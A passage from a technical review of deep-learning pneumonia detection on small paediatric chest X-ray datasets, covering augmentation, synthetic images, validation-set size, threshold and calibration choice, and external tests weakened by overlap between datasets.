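where f is the network, ℓ the loss, yᵢ the label and E_T the average over the random alterations. N does not change, and neither do the labels. Roy Choudhury's 4,172 training images could produce up to 208,600 altered pictures in 50 epochs, all of them of the same children.

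Augmentation makes memorisation harder and teaches the network to ignore differences that do not affect the diagnosis. It works only if the label is still correct for the altered image. Nechaev and colleagues trained on random square crops that covered between 3% and 33% of the radiograph. Crops this small can miss the diseased area but still be labelled "positive".

The alterations should also resemble something that happens in a clinic. Elgendi, Nasir and colleagues (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Image Augmentation in Deep Learning Networks for Detecting COVID-19*, asked radiologists about the geometric ones:

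| Alteration | What it imitates | Radiologists' view |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | A patient off-centre on the detector | Acceptable |
| Rotation | A patient slightly askew | Up to about 5 degrees occurs in practice; 90 degrees not recommended |
| Zoom, equal in both directions | A larger or smaller chest | Possible |
| Stretch in one direction, or shear | Nothing seen in practice | Not recommended |
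| Horizontal flip | A mirror-image chest | Not recommended |
| Vertical flip | An upside-down chest | Not recommended |

They did not ask about brightness and contrast changes, which imitate differences in exposure. These changes cover only some of the differences between X-ray machines, which also vary in sharpness, noise and image-processing software.

The objection to flipping radiographs horizontally is that it puts the heart on the wrong side. Few people have a heart that points to the right, so the network trains partly on anatomy it will almost never encounter. The heart also hides part of the left lung, and a network trained on images with the heart on each side equally often cannot learn that it is usually on the left. The argument for flipping is that pneumonia can affect either lung, and a mirrored opacity is still an opacity. Many developers use the flip, including Hosseinabadi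 and Rohani (2026) in *Deep Learning Approach for the Diagnosis of Pediatric Pneumonia*. Elgendi and colleagues never tested a flip without rotation, so their experiments do not settle the question.

These alterations cannot turn a normal radiograph from Guangzhou into one of a child with heart failure or tuberculosis, or reproduce the patients and equipment of another hospital. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) likewise states that ordinary augmentation stays within the range of the original images and adds no new clinical content. Each altered copy also keeps the original's label, even if that label is wrong.

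### Experiments with augmentation on and off

Elgendi and colleagues also found that augmentation did not improve average performance in internal cross-validation. They trained 17 pretrained networks to recognise COVID-19 on datasets of 100, 374 and 474 radiographs, without augmentation and with each of four published schemes. They scored the networks by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The average was 0.51 without augmentation and between 0.44 and 0.49 with it. The worst scheme rotated images by up to 90 degrees. The best combined small rotations, shifts and flips, and its score was not significantly lower than without augmentation.

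The networks trained for at most eight epochs, which may have been too few to benefit fully from augmentation, because altered images are harder to fit.

In a second experiment, Elgendi and colleagues retrained an earlier COVID-19 network on 100 images. The original augmentation had rotated images by up to 3 degrees and enlarged them by up to a factor of two. Removing it raised accuracy on 5,854 test images from 93.42% to 97.95%. Only 58 of the test images showed COVID-19, so labeling every image negative would have given 99.0% accuracy, and the comparison mostly measures false alarms.

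The test was also largely internal, because most of its images came from the same public collection as the training images. That collection appears to include the Guangzhou dataset. The 1,475 viral pneumonia images in the test set and the 18 in the training set add up to 1,493, the number of viral pneumonia images in the Guangzhou dataset. Only the 58 COVID-19 images came from another hospital, in Vancouver.

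Augmentation did more damage in *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026). The researchers added 2,400 altered copies to a small COVID-19 dataset, 240 at a time. They tilted the radiographs by 45 degrees, rescaled them, raised the contrast and cropped them. Test accuracy fell by an average of 24.75%, which they attribute to overfitting. A tilt of 45 degrees is far outside what the radiologists in Elgendi and colleagues' study considered realistic, so milder changes might have done less harm.

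The closest external test of ordinary augmentation is in *Chester* (Cohen, Bertin and Frappier, 2019). Cohen and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 on NIH radiographs with increasing amounts of rotation, shifting and scaling, then tested it on NIH images and on PadChest images from Spain. The strongest setting, which rotated images by up to 45 degrees, made the network more tolerant of altered test images without reducing performance on unaltered ones. They describe the PadChest results as good, but show them as a chart without stating how much augmentation changed the external AUC. They also had roughly 76,000 training images, so their experiment is weak evidence about a dataset of 5,000.

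*Exploring Image Augmentations for Siamese Representation Learning with Chest X-Rays* (2023) includes external tests on CheXpert and VinDr, but compares pairs of augmentations for self-supervised pretraining. This pretraining depends on augmentation, so the experiment cannot show the effect of leaving it out.

No small-data pneumonia study appears to have trained an ImageNet-pretrained network with and without ordinary augmentation and then reported how each version scored on another hospital's radiographs. Xin and colleagues used augmentation, and their network still performed much worse on the American children's radiographs, but they did not train a version without it.

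Many papers do not test the effect of augmentation, even on their own data. Hosseinabadi and Rohani fine-tuned three networks on 1,000 Guangzhou images with flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, zoom and brightness changes. They report 92.4% accuracy for the best network but give no result without augmentation. That figure also conflicts with their own count of 137 correct answers out of 165, which is 83%.

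### Generated radiographs

A program that generates new radiographs can in principle add more than rotations and crops, because it can combine features that never occurred together in one patient. Early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated images increasingly realistic.

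In *Detection of Coronavirus (COVID-19) Associated Pneumonia based on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Khalifa, Taha and colleagues (2020) used a GAN to expand 624 Guangzhou images to 6,240. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the expanded dataset and reported 99% accuracy, which they present as better than earlier results from the full dataset. But they split the images into training and test sets after generating the new ones, and describe using generated images in both. The GAN may therefore have learned from radiographs later used for testing. If the split was random, about nine in ten test images were generated. The reported accuracy therefore cannot show how well the network would do on real patients, even in Guangzhou.

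Larger experiments have tested whether generated images improve results on real radiographs from other hospitals. *Synthetically enhanced* added ten generated images for each real one from CheXpert. The AUC rose from 0.782 to 0.804 on CheXpert, from 0.749 to 0.770 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.739 to 0.756 on radiographs from Emory, in Atlanta. It rose nearly as much at the other hospitals as on CheXpert, but the gap between them did not shrink.

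Moroianu and colleagues also trained classifiers on generated images alone and compared them with classifiers trained on real MIMIC-CXR images:

| Test images | 66,000 real images | 565,000 generated images |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (internal) | 0.772 | 0.756 |
| CheXpert (external) | 0.700 | 0.715 |
| NIH (external) | 0.661 | 0.702 |
| PadChest (external) | 0.721 | 0.753 |
| VinDr (external) | 0.641 | 0.635 |

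The generated images gave a worse result at the home hospital and better results on three of the four external collections. The difference on VinDr was not significant. It took about 300,000 generated images to match the real ones on the external collections. Adding the 66,000 real images to the 565,000 generated ones made no significant difference on NIH, PadChest or VinDr.

The generator learned from MIMIC-CXR, so it cannot have added information about the other hospitals' equipment or patients. It may have helped by producing a more even mix of findings, ages and sexes than the real collection, or by blurring details specific to the Boston hospital. A generator trained only on a few thousand children's radiographs from Guangzhou would have much less variety to learn from.

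A developer can instead use a generator that someone else has trained. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on radiographs made by general-purpose image generators and tested it on all 5,856 Guangzhou images and on 14,863 RSNA images. It repeated the experiment with images from RoentGen-v2, the generator built by Moroianu and colleagues. The two kinds of generated images gave similar results on the Guangzhou children's radiographs, but those from RoentGen-v2 gave better results on the RSNA images.

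## What can a small validation set tell you?

Developers with few radiographs can set aside only a few for validation. The Kaggle copy of the Guangzhou dataset is an extreme case, with 16 validation images, eight of each class, which is too few to tell a good network from a mediocre one. A few hundred images are enough, but only if they resemble the images the network will later be used on. Vangala and colleagues used 770, and the thresholds they chose on them still worked poorly on the official test split.

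### What 16 images can show

Suppose a network classifies all 16 validation images correctly. Its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, could still be well below 100%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of plausible values, and researchers calculate it so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a perfect score, the exact interval reaches down to the accuracy a at which a network would get all 16 right only 2.5% of the time:

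a¹⁶ = 0.025, so a = 0.025^(1/16) = 0.794

A network that gets one radiograph in five wrong could therefore still achieve a perfect score. The interval for each class is even wider. Eight correct out of eight gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/8), or 63.1%, so a network that correctly classifies all eight normal radiographs might label more than a third of new normal ones as pneumonia.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of calculating intervals on 12 classification tasks, with 19 trained models each. It found the exact method slightly too cautious, and the Wilson interval more accurate on very small samples. The Wilson lower limits are 80.6% and 67.6%, hardly more reassuring than the exact method's.

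Choosing the best of many versions of a network makes matters worse. A network with a true accuracy of 85% gets all 16 images right with a probability of 0.85¹⁶, or 0.074. Training produces a new version, called a checkpoint, after every epoch. If 20 checkpoints each had a true accuracy of 85% and made their errors independently, the chance that at least one had a perfect score would be

1 − (1 − 0.074)²⁰ ≈ 0.79

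Real checkpoints from one training run are correlated, because neighbouring epochs have similar weights and tend to misclassify the same images, which lowers the figure. But developers also try several networks, learning rates and seeds, and each attempt is another chance of a lucky score.

Sixteen images are also often too few to show which of two networks is better. If one has a true accuracy of 95% and the other 85%, and their errors are independent, the worse network matches or beats the better one about a quarter of the time.

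Roy Choudhury replaced the 16 validation images with 521. At an accuracy of 95%, the margin of error on 521 images is about 2 percentage points either way. Specificity is measured only on the 134 normal images, so at 95% its margin is nearly 4 points. *A novel method to enhance pneumonia detection via a model-level ensembling* (2024) also replaced the 16 images, using 1,044 from Kaggle's training folder, and the PneumoniaMNIST split described in *MedMNIST v2* sets aside a tenth of the original training set for validation. Mabrouk and colleagues give fair comparison with other methods as a reason for using the ready-made split, which they describe as having 16 validation images.

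### Stopping, thresholds and calibration

Developers use the validation set to decide when to stop training, where to put the decision threshold and how to correct the network's probabilities. A very small set causes a different problem in each case.

A common stopping rule, which Roy Choudhury used, ends training after ten epochs without improvement. If the developer tracks accuracy on 16 images, that accuracy cannot improve after the first perfect score, so training ends ten epochs later even if the network is still getting better at recognising pneumonia. Tracking the loss avoids this because the loss changes smoothly, but a single image can dominate it. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, which adds 0.29 to the average over 16 images but only 0.009 over 521. With 16 images, the developer may therefore keep the network from an epoch that happens to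 suit one unusual child.

Developers often choose the threshold that maximizes Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which also maximizes balanced accuracy. With only eight normal images in the validation set, specificity can change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points. If all eight score below 0.2 and all eight pneumonia images score above 0.9, every threshold between 0.2 and 0.9 separates the two groups perfectly. On new patients, however, a threshold of 0.2 could produce far more false alarms than one of 0.9.

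Calibration needs even more images, because checking whether 80% of patients with a score near 0.8 have pneumonia requires many patients with such scores. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which changes the formula for the probability to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

where z is the raw score from the network's last layer and T, the temperature, is a single number for all images. A raw score of 3 normally gives a probability of 0.95, but with a temperature of 1.5 it gives 0.88. Temperatures above 1 make the network less confident, and temperatures below 1 make it more confident. The ranking of the images, and therefore the AUC, stays the same.

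Developers choose the temperature, T, that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on the validation set. If the network classifies all 16 images correctly at a threshold of 0.5, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the best fit would turn every probability into almost exactly 0 or 1, even if the network is often wrong on new patients.

### Why 770 images were not enough

Vangala and colleagues had enough validation images to avoid these extremes. They chose each network's threshold by Youden's index and fitted its temperature on the same 770 images. These are the results on the official test split for five of the nine networks:

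| Network | Balanced accuracy, threshold 0.5 | Balanced accuracy, validation threshold | Calibration error before scaling | Calibration error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.642 | 0.784 | 0.248 | 0.191 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.709 | 0.828 | 0.147 | 0.163 |
| Swin-T | 0.699 | 0.809 | 0.193 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.723 | 0.768 | 0.119 | 0.143 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.742 | 0.811 | 0.150 | 0.143 |

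Choosing the threshold on validation images raised the balanced accuracy of all nine networks, by 0.090 on average. The resulting average, 0.787, was still 0.083 below the 0.870 that the best threshold for the test images would have given.

A developer could not use that best threshold in a fair test, because finding it requires the test labels. It is also fitted to chance patterns in those 618 images, which exaggerates the gap. The exaggeration is probably small, though, because a threshold based only on the networks' scores and an assumed share of pneumonia came within 0.007 of the best one.

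A larger validation set from the same pool would have given a more precise threshold for that pool, but it would not have closed the gap. The networks give many normal radiographs in the official test split higher scores than normal radiographs in the training pool, so a threshold that suits the pool is too low for the test split.

Temperature scaling had even less effect. Vangala and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which groups the predictions into 15 bands by confidence:

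ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of images in a band, N is the total number of images, acc_b is the share of the band's images that the network got right, and conf_b is its average confidence on them. An error of 0.17 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about 17 percentage points on average. Scaling lowered the mean error only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it raised the error in 9 of 26 training runs. The reliability part of the Brier score, another measure of miscalibration, rose from 0.066 to 0.071.

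*Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection* (Neo, 2026) found similarly mixed results on PneumoniaMNIST, using images shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of a ResNet-18 from 0.089 to 0.075. It also helped one of three versions of a very small network, but raised the error of the other two from 0.038 to 0.050 and from 0.031 to 0.052. The fitted temperatures for those two were about 0.75, which made their predictions more confident. The networks had seemed underconfident on the validation images, but this was the wrong correction for the test images.

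Neo's ResNet-18 had the same threshold problem. At a threshold of 0.5, it correctly identified 99.7% of pneumonia cases but only 71% of normal radiographs. A higher threshold would have raised specificity to 91% while lowering sensitivity to 95%.

### Can the test set rank the networks?

A test set of 600 images is also small for deciding which of several good networks is best. Vangala and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in each network's AUC by bootstrapping. They drew 618 images at random from the 618 test images, with repeats allowed, recalculated the AUC, and did this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed an interval that extended about 0.02 either side of each network's AUC. Six of the eight pretrained networks had AUCs within 0.028 of one another.

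Two networks can differ in performance even when their intervals overlap, because both were tested on the same images and an unusually hard test set would have lowered both scores. DeLong's test accounts for this by using both networks' outputs on each image to compare their AUCs. Vangala and colleagues applied it to one of their three training runs and found that most differences between the pretrained networks could be due to chance. Their test set can be used to distinguish the strongest networks from the weakest, but not to rank the strongest.

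The same problem affects Roy Choudhury's comparison, which used one split and one seed and reported no intervals. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 made three errors on the 523 test images, and the fine-tuned DenseNet121 made six. The evidence for ResNet-50 would be strongest if its three errors were also among DenseNet121's six, because the networks would then differ on only three images, all in ResNet-50's favour. But if two equally good networks differed on three images, all three would favour the same network a quarter of the time.

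*Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) examined eight Kaggle medical imaging competitions, each of which scored entries on a public and a private test set. In five of them, the typical difference between an entry's two scores was larger than the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10%. The paper recommends testing on at least several hundred cases, ideally thousands, and reporting confidence intervals.

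Few papers followed that advice. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) reviewed 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or lesions) from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than half gave no measure of variability, and only one reported confidence intervals.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) extended the review to 126 classification papers from the same conference. The median test set held 500 images, and the typical gain in accuracy over the next-best method was one percentage point. Only 13% of the papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The researchers estimated the probability that the supposedly better method was no better, and it was above 5% for 86% of the papers and above 30% for 58%. They calculated that supporting a one-point gain takes a test set at least eight times as large,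 or about 4,000 images.

These probabilities depend on how often two networks are right about the same images. The papers did not report this, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other data, which for classification was mostly private. Their conclusion held when they tried higher and lower values, but the probability for any one paper is a rough estimate.

The number of test images needed also depends on the measure. André and colleagues found that, in a typical classification task, about 250 test images gave an interval 0.1 wide. For an interval 0.05 wide, balanced accuracy needed about 1,000 images and AUC needed more. The AUC intervals on the official Guangzhou test split are narrower, at about 0.04, probably because scores so close to 1 have less room to vary.

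### Reusing one public test set

Any team that tries several networks on the official test split and reports the best result has used that split as a validation set. The same selection happens across the literature when many teams test on the same images and the highest scores attract the most attention. Suppose 20 networks all have a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors on the 624 images were independent, the best network would score about 92.2% on average. Similar networks make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller.

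Studies of much larger benchmarks have found less overfitting from reusing test data than this reasoning suggests. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting from ordinary reuse. Varoquaux and Cheplygina note that this finding applies to test sets of at least several thousand cases.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much higher test accuracy is when the best network is chosen on the test set instead of the validation set. They trained 36,000 networks on image and text tasks, with 30 random choices of settings in each run. Choosing on the test set added 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a text task with 2,767 examples. In 35 of 40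 cases, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

The same network came first whether all the networks were tuned on the test set or all were tuned on the validation set. Tuning only one network on the test set gave it an unfair advantage over rivals tuned on the validation set, and with that advantage 18 of the 40 networks overtook a rival. Tables in pneumonia papers may well mix scores from both kinds of tuning, since papers often leave unclear how the researchers chose their settings.

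The gains from choosing settings on the test images could be much larger on the Guangzhou dataset. Fregonara and colleagues drew their validation and test sets at random from the same data, so similar settings worked best on both. The best threshold for the official Guangzhou test split differs from the best one for the training pool, and choosing the threshold on the test images would have raised balanced accuracy by the full 0.083.

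Some studies have no separate test set. *An Efficient Deep Learning Approach to Pneumonia Classification in Healthcare* (Stephen et al., 2019) divided all 5,856 of its images into 3,722 for training and 2,134 for validation. If the researchers used the validation results to adjust the network, its reported accuracy is probably too high, and only a test on new images could show by how much.

Private test images offer some protection against overfitting to a public leaderboard. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes one team's entry in a competition with a public leaderboard of 103 ultrasound frames. Changes that greatly improved results on the public images also helped on the private ones, but public gains below about 0.01 tended to disappear on the private images.

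### Cross-validation, seeds and intervals

A developer with 5,000 radiographs can get a more precise score from the same images through cross-validation, by averaging the scores from several splits. For K random splits, the variance of the average is

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

where σ² is the variance of the score from a single split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits. The first term shrinks as K grows. The second does not vanish, because every split reuses the same limited collection.

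In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measured the benefit of averaging results over several train-test splits, using customer reviews and microscope images of lymph nodes. Averaging over 20 splits reduced the noise from the choice of test images as much as using a single test set up to about 11 times larger. The gain was still growing after five splits, where many researchers stop. Training a network 20 times takes a lot of computation, but fine-tuning one on a few thousand radiographs takes little effort compared with collecting thousands more.

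Each split must keep all of a child's X-rays together, and the validation images must come from the training part. Otherwise the average will be precise but too high. The average also describes the training method rather than any single network a hospital might install.

Training with several seeds shows how much the result depends on chance during training. In the study by Vangala and colleagues, the balanced accuracy of the fine-tuned DenseNet-121 had a standard deviation of 0.041 over three seeds, compared with 0.006 for ResNet-50. With a single run, DenseNet-121 could therefore have ranked near the top or the bottom of the table.

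But varying the seed does not measure how much the score depends on the choice of test images. Neo reports an AUC of 0.974 for ResNet-18, with an interval of about ±0.005 from five seeds on one fixed test set. The bootstrap intervals on almost the same test images were about four times as wide. Eve and colleagues explain that retraining on a fixed split misses one source of error, because test images that happen to be easy are easy for every seed. A paper therefore needs to state whether its interval covers variation from seeds, test images or both.

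André and colleagues warn that confidence intervals are also too narrow if several test images come from the same patient, because the usual methods treat every image as independent. The Guangzhou dataset has about 1.8 images per child. If the correlation between a network's errors on two images of the same child were 0.5, the correct interval would be roughly 18% wider. A bootstrap that resamples children instead of images would account for this correlation.

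None of these methods corrects for a feature that all the images share. Vangala and colleagues' file-property predictor scored almost perfectly in cross-validation on the training pool but did no better than guessing on the official test split. More splits and seeds would only have made the misleading cross-validation score more precise.

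## How do the models do on radiographs from elsewhere?

A network trained on Guangzhou radiographs can fail almost completely on children of the same age in another country. In the clearest test so far, its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.54. The drops were smaller in several tests published in 2026, but some of the "outside" images in those tests also came from Guangzhou.

### From Guangzhou to the United States

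Xin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights on the original Guangzhou training set. They then tested it on the official test split and on 383 NIH radiographs of children aged 1 to 5:

| | Official test split (internal) | NIH children (external) |
|---|---|---|
| Images with pneumonia | 390 | 107 |
| Images without | 234 | 276 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Printed 95% interval | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
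| Sensitivity | 87% | 100% |
| Specificity | 90% | 0% |

The network flagged pneumonia in all 107 NIH images that had it and in at least 275 of the 276 that did not. Its accuracy was therefore about 28%, while labeling every image "normal" would have given 72%. The AUC fell by 0.41, compared with 0.12 in a three-hospital study by Zech and colleagues that used more than 150,000 training radiographs.

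The printed interval for the external AUC looks too narrow. A standard formula gives the standard error of an AUC of A, measured on n₁ images with the disease and n₀ without it:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random pneumonia cases both score higher than one random normal case. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one pneumonia case scores higher than two normal ones. With 107 and 276 images, the standard error is 0.033 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.61. The printed intervals for this test and the internal test both cover only about one standard error either side. The wider interval includes 0.5, so there is no good evidence that the network ranked the American children's radiographs better than chance. The drop from 0.95 is about 12 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

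The sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 0% on the NIH images probably result from using the threshold chosen for the Guangzhou images. Xin and colleagues chose thresholds by Youden's index, which is 0 for that sensitivity and specificity. An AUC of 0.54 means that the index averages 0.04 across all levels of specificity, so the best threshold for the NIH images must have had an index of at least 0.04. Reusing the Guangzhou threshold is a realistic test, because a hospital that installs a network usually gets its threshold too.

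Wrong labels could account for some of the drop. The NIH team labelled its images with a program that searched radiologists' reports for disease terms, and estimated that at least 90% of the labels were right. Xin and colleagues counted "infiltration" and "consolidation" as pneumonia, and infiltration is the finding on which readers agree least. Suppose a share α of the "pneumonia" labels and a share β of the "normal" labels are wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with how the images look. Then

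measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(true AUC − 0.5)

If 10% of the labels in each group were wrong, a true AUC of 0.95 would appear as 0.86. If 60% of the pneumonia labels were wrong, perhaps because most of them were for vague infiltrates, it would still appear as about 0.68. It would fall to 0.54 only if the percentages of wrong labels in the two groups added up to 91%, which would make the labels almost meaningless.

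Many NIH radiographs also include the neck, part of the skull or much of the abdomen, which the Guangzhou images usually leave out. Heat maps suggested that the network responded to these areas. Cropping the NIH images to the chest might have improved the result, and Xin and colleagues recommend testing this. They tried only one network, so another might have done better. The children's ages may also differ between the two datasets. Four- and five-year-olds appear in 55% of the NIH images, but the Guangzhou curators did not publish an age distribution for comparison.

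### Lost ranking and misplaced thresholds

On outside radiographs, a network may no longer give pneumonia cases higher scores than normal ones, which lowers the AUC. Or it may still rank them well but give every image a higher or lower score than before. The AUC does not fall in that case, but the old threshold is now in the wrong place.

Suppose a network's raw scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for normal radiographs and one centred on 2.33 for pneumonia, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is 0.95, and a threshold halfway between the centres gives a sensitivity and specificity of 88%. If a different machine at a new hospital raises every score by 1, the AUC is still 0.95, but specificity falls to 56% while sensitivity rises to 98%. Raising the threshold by 1 returns both to 88%.

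If the two curves at the new hospital are instead only 0.14 apart, the AUC is 0.54. Even the best threshold gives a balanced accuracy of 53%, so adjusting the threshold barely helps.

On the official Guangzhou test split, the networks of Vangala and colleagues ranked images well but raised many false alarms, and misplaced thresholds explain much of this problem. The ResNet-50 of Xin and colleagues ranked the NIH images no better than chance, and its threshold seems to have been misplaced too, since nearly all the images scored above it.

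### The COVID-19 Radiography Database

One of the 2026 tests looks like a clear case of a misplaced threshold. Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, trained a network from random weights on the Guangzhou dataset, partly by teaching it to imitate the outputs of a fine-tuned EfficientNet-B0 that had started from ImageNet. In cross-validation on Guangzhou images, its accuracy was 97.9% and its AUC 0.996. (The researchers chose that training schedule after the standard one had failed on this dataset. A fixed rule gave 92.5%.)

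They then tested the network on normal and viral pneumonia images from the COVID-19 Radiography Database. Accuracy fell to 79.5% and specificity to 59.4%, but sensitivity was 99.4% and the AUC 0.949. They conclude that the network still ranks cases well but diagnoses pneumonia too often.

They describe the database as coming from Qatar and Bangladesh, but those are the countries where many of its compilers worked. The compilers' paper, *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020), names the Kaggle copy of the Guangzhou dataset as a source of both normal and viral pneumonia images, and counts 1,341 normal and 1,345 viral images in that copy. The database's first release had the same numbers, according to release notes reproduced on the website Dataset Ninja. A review, *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020), also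 traces both sets of images to Guangzhou.

The current release still has 1,345 viral pneumonia images, but 10,192 normal ones. *Automated Diagnosis of Chest X-Ray for Early Detection of COVID-19 Disease* attributes the normal images to the RSNA collection and the source that supplied the viral images. The RSNA collection has 8,851 normal images, according to *Exploring the Effect of Image Enhancement Techniques on COVID-19 Detection* (2020). Subtracting those from the 10,192 leaves 1,341, which matches the Guangzhou number.

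All the viral pneumonia images in the test therefore appear to come from the Guangzhou training pool. Vaussenat and colleagues used the whole Guangzhou dataset for cross-validation, so their network had already trained on most or all of these images. The sensitivity of 99.4% mainly reflects that earlier training. This also makes the AUC of 0.949 unreliable, because it is calculated by comparing the network's scores for these images with its scores for normal ones.

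The specificity is more useful. An accuracy of 79.5% fits the reported sensitivity and specificity only if the test included about as many normal images as viral ones. If the normal images were the 1,341 from the first release, the network had also trained on them and would be very unlikely to misclassify 41% of them. The researchers probably drew a sample from the current release, in which 87% of the normal images come from RSNA and mostly show adults. If the network correctly classified 98% of the normal Guangzhou images in such a sample, it did so for only about 54% of the normal RSNA images.

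The test therefore suggests that the network wrongly flags nearly half of normal radiographs from elsewhere as pneumonia. It cannot show whether the network still ranks new patients with pneumonia above those without it, because it probably included no new patients with pneumonia.

### Two more tests from 2026

Neo trained networks on PneumoniaMNIST and tested them, without retraining, on two collections described as external. One was the Guangzhou dataset in its original form. The other was a sample of 500 pneumonia and 500 normal radiographs from RSNA. These are the average AUCs over five seeds:

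| Network | PneumoniaMNIST | Original Guangzhou images | RSNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.746 |
| Very small network, three versions | 0.876 to 0.882 | 0.844 to 0.854 | 0.665 to 0.672 |

The Guangzhou column is not an external test, because PneumoniaMNIST is a cropped and shrunken copy of the same radiographs, as *MedMNIST v2* confirms. Neo acknowledges the shared origin in the discussion but still presents the test as external in the abstract. The small drop probably comes mostly from the change in image preparation.

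The RSNA radiographs come from a different source, and the network was worse at ranking pneumonia cases above normal ones on them. Neo retrained the last layer of the ResNet-18 on 400 RSNA images, which raised the AUC only to 0.763. At a threshold that caught at least 95% of RSNA pneumonia cases, the retrained network correctly identified only 29% of normal radiographs, compared with 91% for the original network on PneumoniaMNIST at the same sensitivity.

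However, this test differed from the training data in three ways. The patients were mostly adults instead of children, the RSNA labels recorded opacities radiologists had marked, and the images were far sharper than the 28 × 28 pixel training images. A network trained on full-size Guangzhou images might lose less of its ranking ability.

Barman and Giri (2026) report the best result of the three in *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection*. They divided each radiograph into 576 small patches, trained residual networks on the patches from scratch and averaged the outputs. Accuracy was about 99% on Guangzhou images and 93%, with an AUC of 0.94, on a second public set of 1,525 pneumonia and 1,525 normal radiographs, which they call fully independent.

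The set's own description contradicts this. *COVID19, Pneumonia and Normal Chest X-ray PA Dataset* (Islam, 2021) lists the Kaggle copy of the Guangzhou dataset and the NIH collection as the sources of the pneumonia and normal images, but does not state how many came from each. The NIH collection has only 1,431 images labelled as pneumonia, according to *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* (Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, 2024). Unless the compilers counted other NIH labels as pneumonia, at least 94 of the set's 1,525 pneumonia images must have come from Guangzhou.

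Barman and Giri tested on all 3,050 images, so they cannot have removed any that also appeared in their training data. If a share g of the test images came from Guangzhou and the networks classified 99% of those correctly, their accuracy on the rest was

(0.93 − 0.99g) / (1 − g)

That gives 91% if a quarter of the images came from Guangzhou, 87% if half did and 75% if three quarters did. Even if all the Guangzhou images came from the official test split, which the researchers did not use for training, they would still be from the same hospital as the training images. The 93% is therefore not a reliable estimate of accuracy elsewhere.

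Other collections overlap in the same way. The company V7 released a COVID-19 dataset that includes, by its own count, 5,863 images from the Guangzhou dataset. RSNA selected its pneumonia images from the NIH collection, so training a network on one and testing it on the other is not an external test either. Researchers can easily miss these overlaps because each compilation has a new name and often renames the image files.

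### Small COVID-19 models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks on a few hundred radiographs or fewer. Haynes and colleagues cite a review by Roberts and colleagues of 37 such papers, which found that 29 had no external test. To fill this gap, Haynes's team retrained several well-known designs on a collection of 184 COVID-19 images and 5,000 others, keeping part of it for the internal test.

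They built three outside test sets and checked where the images came from. The first combined newly added COVID-19 images from the same public collection that had supplied the training cases with radiographs from a hospital in Brazil. They removed known duplicates but considered this a weak external test, because both groups of COVID-19 images came partly from the same websites. The second consisted of images from hospitals in several countries. The third came from one hospital in Granada, Spain, with 426 positive and 426 negative cases. These are the AUCs, averaged over three training runs:

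| Network and starting point | Internal | Mixed web and Brazil | Several countries | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet, designed for COVID-19 | 1.000 | 0.553 | 0.552 | 0.510 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, only last layer trained | 0.989 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.609 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 0.946 | 0.718 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet then NIH radiographs | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.764 | 0.743 |
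| DenseNet-121, NIH and private COVID-19 radiographs | 0.881 | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.772 |

DarkCovidNet fell from a perfect score to little better than guessing. The two networks pretrained only on ImageNet also lost most of their ranking ability. One of them, a ResNet-18, had a frozen backbone, so freezing did not prevent this loss, but the two networks differ too much in design to compare freezing directly with fine-tuning.

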